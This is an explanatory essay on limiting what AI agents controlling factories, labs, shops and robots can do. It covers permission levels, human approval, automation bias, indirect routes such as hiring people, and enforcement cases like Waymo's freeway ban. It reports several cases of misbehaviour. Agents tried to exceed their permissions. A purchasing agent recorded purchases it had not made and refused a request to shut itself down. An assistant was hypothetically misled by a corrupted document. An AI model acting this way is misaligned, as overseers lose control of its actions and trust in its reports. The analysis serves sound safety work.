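The principles of least privilege and deny by default don't specify how detailed a permission should be. Suppose the paint shop's agent uses a "set temperature" command, which takes an oven number and a temperature, to keep oven 3 between 160 and 180°C while paint hardens on steel panels. If the permission allows the command without restricting the oven or temperature, the agent can also set oven 3 to 400°C, or heat oven 5 while somebody is cleaning it.

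Microsoft's system checks permissions at five levels. The table applies them to the oven.

| Level | What the system checks | Permission for the paint shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | May this agent use the control system at all? | Yes |
| Tool | Which equipment may it use? | Ovens, but no robots |
| Function | Which commands may it send? | "Set temperature", but not "change alarm limit" |
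| Value | Which values may the command contain? | Oven 3, from 160 to 180°C |
| Context | When, and how often? | During a scheduled batch, up to four changes an hour |

A value limit can still allow a bad command. If the next batch is plastic trim that softens at 120°C, a command to heat the oven to 160°C is within the limit but ruins the load. Malik and colleagues report a similar weakness in their system, which compares values with text patterns and so cannot express every rule about what a command means. To catch the error, the oven's rule would have to look up the batch record, which would work only if somebody had entered the right material.

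The check also has to run before every command. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about systems that check permissions only at startup. An agent that gets permission for oven 3 at 6 a.m. might still have it at 9 a.m., when a technician has opened the oven for repair. Microsoft's check takes 3.2 milliseconds on average, which is negligible for an oven. It would be too slow for a controller that corrects a motor every millisecond, so limits on fast movements have to be inside the controller.

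Permissions tend to accumulate because an engineer adds one for an urgent job and nobody removes it. An expiry date on every permission would help, since somebody would have to ask for it again. Microsoft limits extra access to eight hours for people and fixed programs that change settings.

### Access control in use

Microsoft had used the system for eight months when Malik and colleagues described it. It covered more than 20 agents, which together carried out about 450 operations a day. The researchers recorded no unauthorised changes and 47 attempts by agents to exceed their permissions, or roughly one in every 2,300 operations. The system blocked all 47.

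Most refusals came at the level of values, which supports the case for checking them. The agents also regularly tried to use tools they did not have, because they had invented abilities for themselves. An owner who relied on an agent to identify its own role would have missed these attempts. The system wrongly blocked only 0.3% of legitimate operations, or one or two a day.

The absence of unauthorised changes shows that the refusals worked, but it is little evidence of how the agents would have behaved with more freedom. The agents could not change network devices themselves. To have one repaired, they had to request a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people had written, reviewed and tested. A harmful change that the rules allowed would not have counted as unauthorised. An agent can still choose the wrong playbook, or the right one for the wrong device, so playbooks need value limits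 too. The figures come from the company that built the system.

The agents at the Advanced Photon Source have similar restrictions. Du and colleagues describe their experience with them but do not count errors or refusals. To measure the quality of the accelerator's electron beam, for example, an agent chooses the settings and starts an existing measurement routine, which controls the magnets. In another system, each of five specialised agents has only the tools for its own work, so the agent that moves motors cannot overwrite data files.

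One of the facility's control programs prevents conflicts by running scans and equipment changes one at a time, so it rejects an agent's request to move a motor during a scan. But it cannot detect when a person moves the same motor by another route. The software that connects agents to it also has no approval step and leaves that to the agent's program. If that program has no approval step either, the equipment will move without review. A plant with this design should connect only agents whose programs require approval, and should test that step before the first command.

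### Passing permissions from a coordinator to its robots

Permissions become harder to track when one system directs others. Suppose a learning system coordinates ten robots in a warehouse. The simplest arrangement is for the coordinator to share its password with every robot, which lets each of them do anything the coordinator can. A thief who took over one floor-sweeping robot could then command the forklifts.

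Du and colleagues state a better rule: "Delegation does not enlarge the worker's permissions." Each robot keeps its own identity and limits, and the coordinator can only ask for actions within those limits. The task should narrow the permission further. A forklift that may carry pallets anywhere in the east hall might be permitted to carry them only from bay 2 to bay 5 until noon. If the coordinator has no right to move toxic materials, the forklift should reject its orders to move them, even if it may accept the same orders from a person.

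Some AI agents can create further agents to handle parts of a job. The same rule would apply to each new agent. The owner should cap the number of new agents and cancel their permissions when the job ends.

These rules restrict orders but don't ensure that the information behind them is correct. Suppose an inspection robot may only look at tanks and report what it sees. It reports that tank 3 is empty, so the coordinator sends a cleaning robot to open the hatch. Each robot stays within its permissions, but if the report is wrong, the inspection robot has in effect opened a full tank. Malik and colleagues say their system does not fully solve this problem, which arises whenever one agent acts on another's output. For a hazardous step like this, the hatch's controller could read the tank's level sensor itself before unlocking the hatch.

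### The combined powers of a fleet

A robot's permissions can be reduced to suit its task, but a coordinator can combine the permissions of all the machines it commands. Suppose one robot is allowed to open the solvent store to take deliveries, a second is allowed to carry open containers to the mixing room, and an energy-saving agent is allowed to switch off the ventilation. Three managers approved these permissions on different days, and each permission was reasonable on its own. A coordinator that commands all three machines can fill the mixing room with flammable vapour, which none of the managers considered.

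The number of possible combinations of robot actions grows too fast for anyone to review them one by one. If ten robots can each do five things, an assessor has 50 single actions to check, 2,250 sequences of two actions by different robots, and 90,000 sequences of three actions by three different robots. Most are harmless, but the assessor has no quick way to find the harmful ones.

An assessor can still treat the coordinator as one machine with the powers of the whole fleet, and ask what harm those powers could do in the worst combination. The owner can then divide control. In this example, the coordinator would still control the solvent store and the carrying robot, while a conventional controller that takes no orders from it would run the ventilation. This loses some of the energy saving but prevents all dangerous sequences of this kind.

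A fleet with several coordinators also needs a way to settle conflicts. Du and colleagues recommend a lock that lets only one system control a piece of equipment at a time, records which one, and releases it safely if that system fails. Nothing yet does this for agents that try to use the same part of the accelerator. They report that this has caused no practical problems so far because agents can change so little, but they expect to need it as the number of agents grows.

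### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team can also cause harm without any dangerous combination of permissions, because each agent leaves a problem to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that ran on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose which mattered more. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another.

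With Mythos Preview, an advanced model from Anthropic, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's programs. The test included 28 patients with sepsis, so the team's programs missed about 16 or 17 more of them on average. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for two weaker ones.

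The cause seems to be diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they noticed. These differences explained 84% of the average gap. That figure depends on another Claude model's reading of the agents' records, and this kind of statistical link cannot prove the cause.

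The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap. An owner therefore cannot predict a team's behavior by testing one agent alone, or by testing the team on a different job.

The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the work, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements before assigning tasks. The lead made the team more likely to test and repair the program, while the written requirements seemed to make each agent more cautious. Letting the agents chat as a group or review one another's work did not reliably help.

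All the models came from Anthropic, and none of the tasks involved robots, but a warehouse could easily have the same problem. A robot that moves pallets might detect a puddle of solvent and drive round it because spills are the cleaning robot's job. Strict permissions could make this more likely, since they give each robot a reason to treat anything outside its task as someone else's job.

A safety lead that can change anything would conflict with least privilege and be an attractive target for attackers. One compromise is to let the lead read every sensor and put any robot into its safe state, but not start or redirect one. Unlike the lead in the experiment, it would have to leave repairs to others, so the owner should test whether the weaker role still works. A person could also serve as the lead.

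### Which commands need a person

Government agencies agree that people should approve the most serious actions. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions" and minimum permissions for agents in general. Its joint guidance with other agencies is stricter, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. CISA advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, and warns that a problem can get worse before operators notice it.

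An owner has to turn "high-impact" into a list of commands. For the paint shop it might start like this:

| Command | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a temperature | Agent | Changes nothing |
| Set oven 3 between 160 and 180°C | Agent | The controller enforces the range |
| Put the oven into its safe state | Agent or any worker | Waiting for approval could cause harm |
| Heat an oven outside its usual range | Person, after checking the load | Could start a fire |
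| Restart after a safety stop | Person at the oven; no access for the agent | Somebody may be inside |
| Change an alarm limit | Engineer; no access for the agent | Weakens the protection itself |

The agent should not be able to ask to use the last two commands, because it could repeat the request until a tired person agrees. Microsoft similarly bars agents from proposing its riskiest changes, which need several people's approval.

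A person who has to approve an action also needs enough time to think. Suppose a reactor is 20°C below its danger limit and starts to warm by 2°C a minute, which gives the operator ten minutes. If it takes one minute to notice the alarm, four to understand it and two to act, three minutes are left. At 5°C a minute, the operator has only four minutes and is still working out the cause when the reactor reaches its limit, so the response has to be automatic.

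A person cannot usefully approve each movement of a robot arm that moves a metre in a second, but can approve a whole job, such as moving 40 parts from one tray to one fixture before noon at half a metre per second. Conditions may change after the approval. For example, a tank that was 40% full when an operator approved adding acid might be 80% full by the time the pump starts. Du and colleagues recommend that each approval specify the equipment, the change and the conditions under which it is valid, and that the control software check these again just before it acts. An agent's memory of an earlier approval should not count as approval.

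### 2,000 approvals a day

Even a careful list of commands that need approval can produce too many requests. If a factory's agents send 2,000 such commands a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, the checking takes about 17 hours, more than two people could finish in full eight-hour shifts without a break. One person doing it all in a single shift would have about 14 seconds for each command.

Even with the desk staffed around the clock, the person on duty would spend about 70% of the time checking commands. If requests arrived at random, they would wait an average of 34 seconds for the approver, and much longer during busy spells. Production managers would soon notice the delay and press for quicker approvals.

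Suppose an approver reviews 2,000 commands a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. If the approver is hurried and misses one in ten of the dangerous commands, one gets through every five days on average. An interlock that failed one time in ten would be at the bottom of SIL 1, the lowest safety grade.

The owner could have a conventional program sort the commands, pass the routine ones and send only 40 a day to a person. Reviewing those at five minutes each would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the approver might miss only one dangerous command in 50. But if the program wrongly passes 5% of the dangerous commands as routine, one still gets through about every seven days, hardly better than before, and most of those that get through would never reach the approver. Sorting therefore helps only if strict limits in the controller make the commands it passes as routine safe even when the program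 is wrong.

### Automation bias

People who check a computer's work are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without enough checking or to overlook a problem because the computer did not flag it. In a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and some followed its wrong advice even though other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

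*SoK* (Thapa, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, describes how this might happen in an electricity control room. An attacker corrupts a document that an AI assistant relies on, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching step. The operator, who is short of time, tired of alarms and missing some information, accepts the step because it looks like normal procedure. The extra strain then spreads to neighbouring systems. The scenario is hypothetical, and neither it nor the flight experiment shows how often operators make mistakes when approving factory commands.

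An owner can measure how often approvers miss unsafe commands. Supervisors could add unsafe test commands to the queue, block them from reaching any machine, and count how many the approvers reject. If the approvers reject all 60 test commands, the 3/n rule for failure rates puts their true miss rate below about 5%. The result is useful only if the test commands resemble real mistakes and the approvers cannot recognise them as tests. A long run of approvals with no rejections is not evidence of careful checking, because an approver who never reads the commands would produce the same record.

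Besides the agent's explanation, the approval screen should show the current and proposed values, a reading from a sensor the agent cannot alter, and what will happen if the approver does nothing. Most commands should be refused if the approver does not respond within a set time, so that they are not approved by default when no one is at the desk.

CISA also warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. This would weaken human approval as a safeguard, because an operator who has not run an oven for two years may no longer recognise a strange setting. The owner could have operators run the ovens themselves for one shift a month. In a plant with three shifts a day, this would give up roughly 1% of the controller's savings, and it would show whether the staff could take over if the owner had to disconnect the agent.

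## Indirect routes: hired people, suppliers and factories that build factories

Network boundaries and permissions restrict the commands that a learning system sends to machines, but not whom it hires, what it buys or what code it writes for someone else to install. An AI agent with a web browser and a payment card could pay a person to open a valve, even if it controls no actuators itself.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an agent gains every physical ability of the people it hires, from driving a car to moving objects. But those people can also refuse, ask questions or call the police. Each indirect route passes through at least one person or company that could stop it:

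| Route | Where a check can sit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring people | The job marketplace and the payment account | Each worker may see only one small task |
| Buying parts or machines | The payment account and the supplier's identity check | A real person may buy on the agent's behalf |
| Contract manufacturing | The manufacturer's review of the drawings | One part seldom reveals what the whole machine does |
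| Remote laboratories and DNA orders | Screening before anyone makes the order | Suppliers vary in how well they screen |
| Software that others install | Code review, and a gateway that accepts only reviewed code | Reviewers miss faults |

### Shops with an AI manager

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claude compared suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers in three cities. Claude had no access to a payment system, so a person checked every purchase. People also delivered the goods and stocked the shelves.

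Staff caught mistakes that a spending limit would have missed. The model was ready to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, it began negotiating to hire an employee as a security officer. It had no authority to hire anyone, and its offer of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage.

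Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI manager that ran on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic found that the two agents shared many blind spots. An AI approver built on the same model is therefore a poor replacement for the person who checks purchases.

Andon Labs later let agents spend money and recruit staff. According to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026), an agent called Luna received $100,000, a corporate card and a three-year lease to open a shop in San Francisco. Five months later the balance was $61,186. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, so an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts kept the job. After Andon's staff told Luna to look up its own rules, it recommended dismissal, which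 people reviewed and carried out.

Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) that Luna had hired two full-time workers, but that Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The workers and the authorities can therefore hold a company responsible, which may not be possible with an anonymous job listing.

Another Andon agent bought supplies for a Fortune conference. It refused to buy firearms and was not fooled by a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything in a rush the night before. It also refused when a Fortune employee asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. The refusal may have been correct, since the employee did not run the system, but an owner should be able to stop a purchasing agent by cancelling its card, without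 asking the agent.

According to Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the AI manager of Andon's café ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. They could catch the mistake because they knew the kitchen, whereas a stranger hired only to deliver the eggs would have had no reason to object.

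### Strangers hired by the task

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents offer people money for single tasks. At first it paid workers through cryptocurrency wallets without traditional safeguards, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. The site now advertises more than 787,000 profiles and holds payments in escrow until the job is done.

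Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 tasks from the first two weeks. Of these, 99 (33%) came through software connections. One account asked for someone to deliver a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with dimensions and camera holes, and explained, "I need a body." A third paid people to phone a public library and send the answers straight back to a computer. Some accounts posted a new task about every minute, which suggests automation, but a person could still have been directing them.

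Workers had filled fewer than 3% of the openings, and only 14 of the 303 tasks required someone to be at a particular location. By October the site was still mainly a marketplace for people. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) cites a count by researcher Iman YeckehZaare in which 676 of 779 listings were labelled "human" and 72 were labelled as an agent or bot. Nobody can verify those labels from public data. In the February sample, almost every task that came through a software connection was also labelled "human", so the October count probably understates the share of software.

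Workers can refuse a dangerous job only if they can see the danger. Suppose an agent wants a chemical released in a ventilation shaft. It could pay one person to collect a parcel, a second to leave it on a roof and a third to open a hatch for "an inspection". Each task looks harmless on its own, as with the robots in the mixing room, whose permissions were safe only separately. The person who approves the agent's spending might see the pattern if the payments for all the tasks go through one account. The building's owner can also stop the third worker, whoever hired them, by requiring visitors to name a contact on site who expects them.

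Marketplaces can screen job listings too. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as flagging requests for shared passwords or for contact outside the site. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, with only one false alarm. But they wrote the rules after labelling the tasks and tested them on the same tasks, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Their six categories of abuse contain only 35 entries, so it is unclear how the rules could have correctly flagged 51 tasks. They accept that a careful poster could avoid the rules by rewording a request or splitting it up.

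A spending limit works better against large purchases than against cheap labour. The median task in the sample paid $25 per worker. A limit of $1,000 a month would stop an agent from buying an industrial robot but still let it pay for 40 tasks at that price. A short list of approved payees, with all other payments refused by default, protects an owner better.

This protection depends on an owner who wants to control the agent. If the agent's user is a criminal, the bank has to notice its payments. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized well under 1% of the money that criminals laundered through the financial system. That figure concerns people moving criminal proceeds, so it does not measure how often banks would notice an AI agent's small payments. It is still a reason not to rely on banks alone.

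### Suppliers and contract manufacturers

A supplier can check that the buyer exists, has a lawful use for the goods and holds any licence the law requires. Such checks are common for explosives and radioactive materials but rare for motors, pumps and computer parts. Even strict checks can fail. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that it had set up three fictitious companies to apply for licences to buy radioactive materials, and that one of them got a licence. A visit to the premises is a better test than a form, because a learning system can fill in a form more easily than it can produce a working factory.

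A contract machine shop that receives a drawing of a steel shaft can check the dimensions but can't tell whether the shaft is for a pump or a weapon. If an agent splits a machine's parts among ten shops, no shop sees the whole design. The company that assembles the parts is in the best position to review the design, so a rule could require that company to know the machine's purpose and who is responsible for it. RAND's proposed ban on fully autonomous production of hazardous materials might not apply to this route, since people do much of the work.

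### Remote laboratories and DNA orders

A remote, or cloud, laboratory runs experiments that customers send over the internet. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks describe using such a laboratory to make proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 designed each round of experiments and interpreted the results, while robotic equipment handled the liquids. The cost per gram fell by 40% against the previous best, and the amount of protein per litre rose by 27%. R&D World reports that the work took 36,000 experiments over six months and produced a harmless fluorescent protein at $422 a gram.

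That is almost 200 experiments a day, too many for one person to review carefully. The laboratory could instead approve a list of ingredients and amounts once, stock the machines with only those ingredients, and have software reject any experiment outside the list. People would then review only requests to change the list.

Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) has since opened a web service with more than 70 instruments. A scientist can describe an experiment in ordinary language, and an AI agent replies at once with a price and an assessment of whether the equipment can run it. Whether the laboratory should run it is a separate question that depends as much on the customer's identity as on the protocol, since the same steps may be routine for a vaccine company but alarming from an unknown buyer.

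A design check can also run before the order leaves the customer. *PEN-STACK* (2026) gives language models a set of tools for planning changes to genomes. One of the tools runs a biosecurity check before it submits a design to a cloud laboratory. If the check flags the design, the tool refuses and produces no instructions for the laboratory. This prevents accidents by agents that use the tool, but the laboratory still has to repeat the check because a customer could send it an order directly.

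Suppliers of synthetic DNA compare orders with sequences from dangerous organisms, and many also check the customer. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, a team led by Microsoft researchers tested the screening software on toxins that AI had redesigned to look different from the natural ones. Some programs missed many of these toxins at first, but after an update, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

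In practice, screening can be much worse than the software. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 had sent them. A buyer refused by a supplier with excellent screening can still order from one with none. The United States has now imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts gave them tempered praise, according to a *Science* report listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

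Order screening also works only if the laboratory buys its DNA from a supplier. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) describes AutoDNA, an autonomous laboratory that can synthesise, copy and sequence DNA itself. With equipment like this, the check has to be built into the synthesiser or the software that controls it.

There is no public evidence that an AI agent has obtained biological materials or made a dangerous organism on its own initiative, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. RAND researchers still think no single safeguard is enough. They recommend restricting access to capable models, screening ingredients, detecting misuse, and having a response ready when these fail, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

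### Code that someone else installs

A learning system with no connection to a press can still write the press's control program, which a technician can install from a memory stick. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that wrote programs to move a robot arm between laboratory instruments. Working from photographs of the laboratory and the model numbers of its equipment, the agents built a simulation of the room and practised in it before writing the programs. One instrument was designed for people to load by hand, so the agents had to work out how to open its spring-loaded drawer.

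In the main experiment, the system made cadmium sulphide quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow, in a 96-well plate. A person approved the plan. The system wrote a program of 236 commands for the liquid-handling robot, tested it in a simulator and recorded its hash, a checksum that changes if anyone alters the file. A gateway in front of the robot would reject any program with a different hash.

The hash is a very reliable check that the program has not changed since the review, but it gives no evidence that the review was good. In this experiment, the agent verified its own program and a human approved the plan. For a more dangerous process, an engineer or a separate tool should check the commands before anyone records the hash.

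Human reviewers also miss things, especially things hidden on purpose. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund found a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used data compression program, after noticing that remote logins took half a second too long. A trusted contributor had added it, and it had already reached test versions of several operating systems. Machine code for a valve is shorter and easier to review than an operating system, and engineers can limit the damage from anything reviewers miss by running the code behind the interlocks and value limits that apply to any other command.

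Code written by an agent can keep running after the agent is disconnected. Once Bai's agents had a procedure that worked, they saved it as an ordinary script, which the robot could then run without them unless something unexpected happened. An owner who switches off an agent should therefore find and review the scripts it wrote. A rule about trained systems should specify whether it covers these scripts, just as it should for a table of settings copied from a network.

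### Hawkins on replication

All these routes depend on other people's factories and laboratories. A system that could build its own factories would depend on them much less, and its reach could grow without anyone deciding to extend it. In self-replicating manufacturing, production equipment makes more production equipment with little or no human work.

Hawkins, who expects brain-like AI to have no motives unless somebody adds them, thinks replication is the real danger. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says almost all the existential risks people can control involve things that copy themselves. He worries far more about an engineered virus than an intelligent machine, because the virus needs only a host to spread. Copying also makes evolution possible. He would regulate intelligent machines like other dangerous technologies, but he thinks people should never create a self-replicating system.

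He also doubts that anyone could soon build a self-replicating factory, which would have to mine its own materials, supply its own energy and run every step of production. He does not expect one within a hundred years. Fridman objects that intelligence and replication are harder to separate in business, because the smarter machines become, the more profitable it is to let them build each other.

Fridman's objection seems right. A virus replicates without intelligence, but a factory is much harder to copy, and intelligent machines would supply much of the engineering needed to copy one. Hawkins's definition of self-replication is also too narrow for a safety rule. It excludes any factory in which people take part, unless somebody has tricked them into it. But a factory that makes 99% of its parts and pays people for the rest could grow very quickly without tricking anyone.

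A rule for all "robots that build robots" would be too broad. It would cover the Japanese company Fanuc, which has used its own robots to assemble robots for decades, with chips, bearings and castings from many suppliers. A useful rule has to consider how much of a factory its own machines can make.

### The lunar factory and the imported parts

NASA's summer 1980 study, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, proposed landing a "seed" factory of about 100 tonnes on the Moon. Robots would mine the soil, extract metals, make parts and assemble a second factory within about a year. The team thought making every part there was unnecessary. It considered 90% to 96% realistic, with the rest, such as electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, coming from Earth. Nobody has built such a factory, so these remain design estimates.

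If a factory makes a share c, by weight, of the parts for new equipment, it must import the remaining 1 − c. Each imported tonne is therefore enough for 1/(1 − c) tonnes of new equipment.

| Share made on site | Tonnes built per tonne imported | Imports for a 100-tonne copy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 10 tonnes |
| 95% | 20 | 5 tonnes |
| 96% | 25 | 4 tonnes |
| 99% | 100 | 1 tonne |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 100 kilograms |

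The last few percentage points of local production matter most. Raising the local share from 90% to 95% doubles the amount that each imported tonne supports, and a further rise to 99% multiplies it by five.

Whoever controls the imports can turn exponential growth into linear growth. Suppose the lunar factory could double every year and makes 96% of its parts, but Earth sends only 40 tonnes a year. It can then build at most 1,000 tonnes a year. It still doubles for the first four years, reaching 1,600 tonnes, and then adds 1,000 tonnes a year. After ten years it weighs 7,600 tonnes, compared with about 102,000 tonnes if imports were unlimited.

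Wear makes the limit stronger. If equipment lasts ten years on average, a colony that can build 1,000 tonnes a year eventually needs all of that output for replacements, and its size levels off at about 10,000 tonnes. A regulator could also shrink an existing colony by stopping the imports and letting its machines wear out, but this would take years and be far too slow for an emergency stop.

### When the parts stop being a limit

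Controlling the parts stops working if the factory learns to make them. With the same 40 tonnes of imports a year, a factory that raised the share it makes itself from 96% to 99% could build 4,000 tonnes a year instead of 1,000. At 100% it would need no imports. The factory might also redesign its products to avoid the controlled part, for example by using older chips that it can make or buy elsewhere. An inspector would have to check the share regularly, because an import limit that worked last year could now allow four times as much production as intended.

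Weight can also be misleading. If the factory makes all of a 70-kilogram robot except 200 grams of chips, it makes 99.7% of the robot by weight, and one tonne of chips is enough for 5,000 robots. A smuggler could bring that tonne in by van, or an owner could store several years' supply. A regulator should count chips instead of weighing them, and include those already in the warehouse.

The best part to control is therefore one that every machine needs, that few companies can make and that takes years to learn to make. Advanced chips meet these conditions much better than steel or motors. The limit also has to take effect before the fleet is large enough to do the harm in question, because stopping its growth doesn't remove the robots already built.

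The system that runs the factory must not control the supply. If it can pay people to order chips through a dozen small companies, people in the supply chain may not know they are helping a factory copy itself. Hawkins allowed for this when he mentioned trickery. The main safeguard is then the supplier's identity check, which needs to cover who will use the chips as well as who is paying.

### Guidelines for molecular manufacturing

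Researchers in molecular manufacturing, which would build products by placing molecules one at a time, also proposed deliberate dependence. The Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing drafted safety guidelines after a 1999 workshop. Under the guidelines, a replicating machine must not be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers can prevent this by making it need a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature. The guidelines also discourage any design that could evolve, and recommend encrypting the machine's instructions so that a copying error ruins them instead of producing a working variant.

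Nobody has built such a machine, so the guidelines have no safety record. They seem well suited to a simple replicator that follows fixed instructions. They would protect less against an intelligent system that manages its own production, because it could look for a substitute for the missing ingredient or write new instructions. In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler argued that manufacturers do not need free-roaming replicators. A fixed factory could make the same products and would be far easier to fence, inspect and disconnect from its supplies.

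### How fast robot factories might grow

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI could speed up physical production in three stages. First, AI would direct human workers, which might raise output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories using roughly current technology might double about once a year. Mature nanotechnology might later cut the doubling time to weeks or days.

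An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. One that doubles every year would be about 1,000 times larger after ten years. A regulator there who took two years to agree on a limit would face four times as many machines at the end as at the start.

Critics doubt that growth could stay so fast. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that whatever is essential and hard to improve may limit growth, even if machines do everything else cheaply. This is the imported-parts problem for a whole economy. A robot can assemble a motor in minutes, but the motor needs copper, and a new copper mine often takes more than ten years to open. The motor factory also needs land, electricity and permits. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and found explosive growth plausible, but thought the evidence did not justify high confidence.

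Andon's businesses provide a little evidence on the first stage. An AI manager can already recruit and direct people, but Luna's shop lost money and the Stockholm café bought eggs it could not cook. One shop and one café are weak evidence about factories, and models are improving quickly. The second stage is further away, because robots still fail at many simple tasks and no factory makes nearly all of its own equipment.

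The forecasts therefore differ mostly on when the remaining inputs will stop limiting growth. A government can prepare without settling that question. It could require the owner of any highly automated robot factory to report what share of its own equipment the factory can make, which parts it still buys, and how many months' supply of those parts it has in stock. If the share rises from 90% to 95% while the stock grows, the government can require someone outside the company to approve each further delivery of the scarce parts.

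## Enforcing a restriction

A duty to report or to ask for approval is useful only if somebody can find out when an owner ignores it. Enforcement runs from a register of machines to an order to stop one, and each step needs different evidence:

| Step | Who could do it | What they would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A regulator, from filings by sellers and owners | Machine, site, software version, responsible person |
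| Permission | A licensing agency with independent assessors | Test results, operating limits, a way to stop safely |
| Inspection | Safety inspectors or an insurer's engineers | Installed software, network connections, a live test of the interlock |
| Incident reports | Owners, workers, police | Time, command, which limit the machine crossed |
| Penalties | The agency or a court | Proof of the violation and an estimate of the gain |
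| Order to stop | The agency, with court review | Evidence of imminent danger |

### Registers and permits

Inspectors cannot visit a site they don't know about, so they need a register. California has a simple one for driverless cars. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, which sets the state's rules for running such cars on public roads, requires each car's registration card to identify it as autonomous. The department also has few companies to watch. A California State Assembly paper counts 36 with permits to test cars with a driver and six with permits to test without one. A register of learned controllers in factories would be far longer, and nobody could spot an unregistered controller from the street. Sellers and owners could both report each installation, so that a mismatch between their reports would prompt a visit.

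To get a permit under the same rules, a carmaker must test for at least 50,000 miles and submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. It must also define the roads and conditions the cars are designed for and certify that they cannot drive themselves anywhere else, which makes a capability restriction a condition of the permit.

The company has to apply again before it adds a type of road, an area or a vehicle model, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. It does not have to apply again before it installs a new version of the driving software, though much of the car's safety depends on it. A factory permit should therefore name the software version as well as the task and the area.

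### How California barred Waymo from freeways

Two California agencies license Waymo. The DMV decides where and how its cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates its passenger service. The company's permissions were still growing in August 2026, when the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's passenger safety plan for a larger area and a new vehicle. The DMV had already accepted both.

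Waymo had begun offering freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving easy to learn but very hard to master. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing with the federal road safety agency, describes six occasions in April 2026 when cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

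Waymo's own safety committee took the cars off freeways the next day. The company recalled 3,871 vehicles by sending them new software, and began to return to freeways on 25 June. The filing describes the fix but does not mention any outside test of it.

The fix failed that autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, highway patrol cars were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco when a Waymo tried to pass them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, and video of the encounter spread widely. Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. The cars hit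 nothing in the closed-lane incidents, and nobody was hurt.

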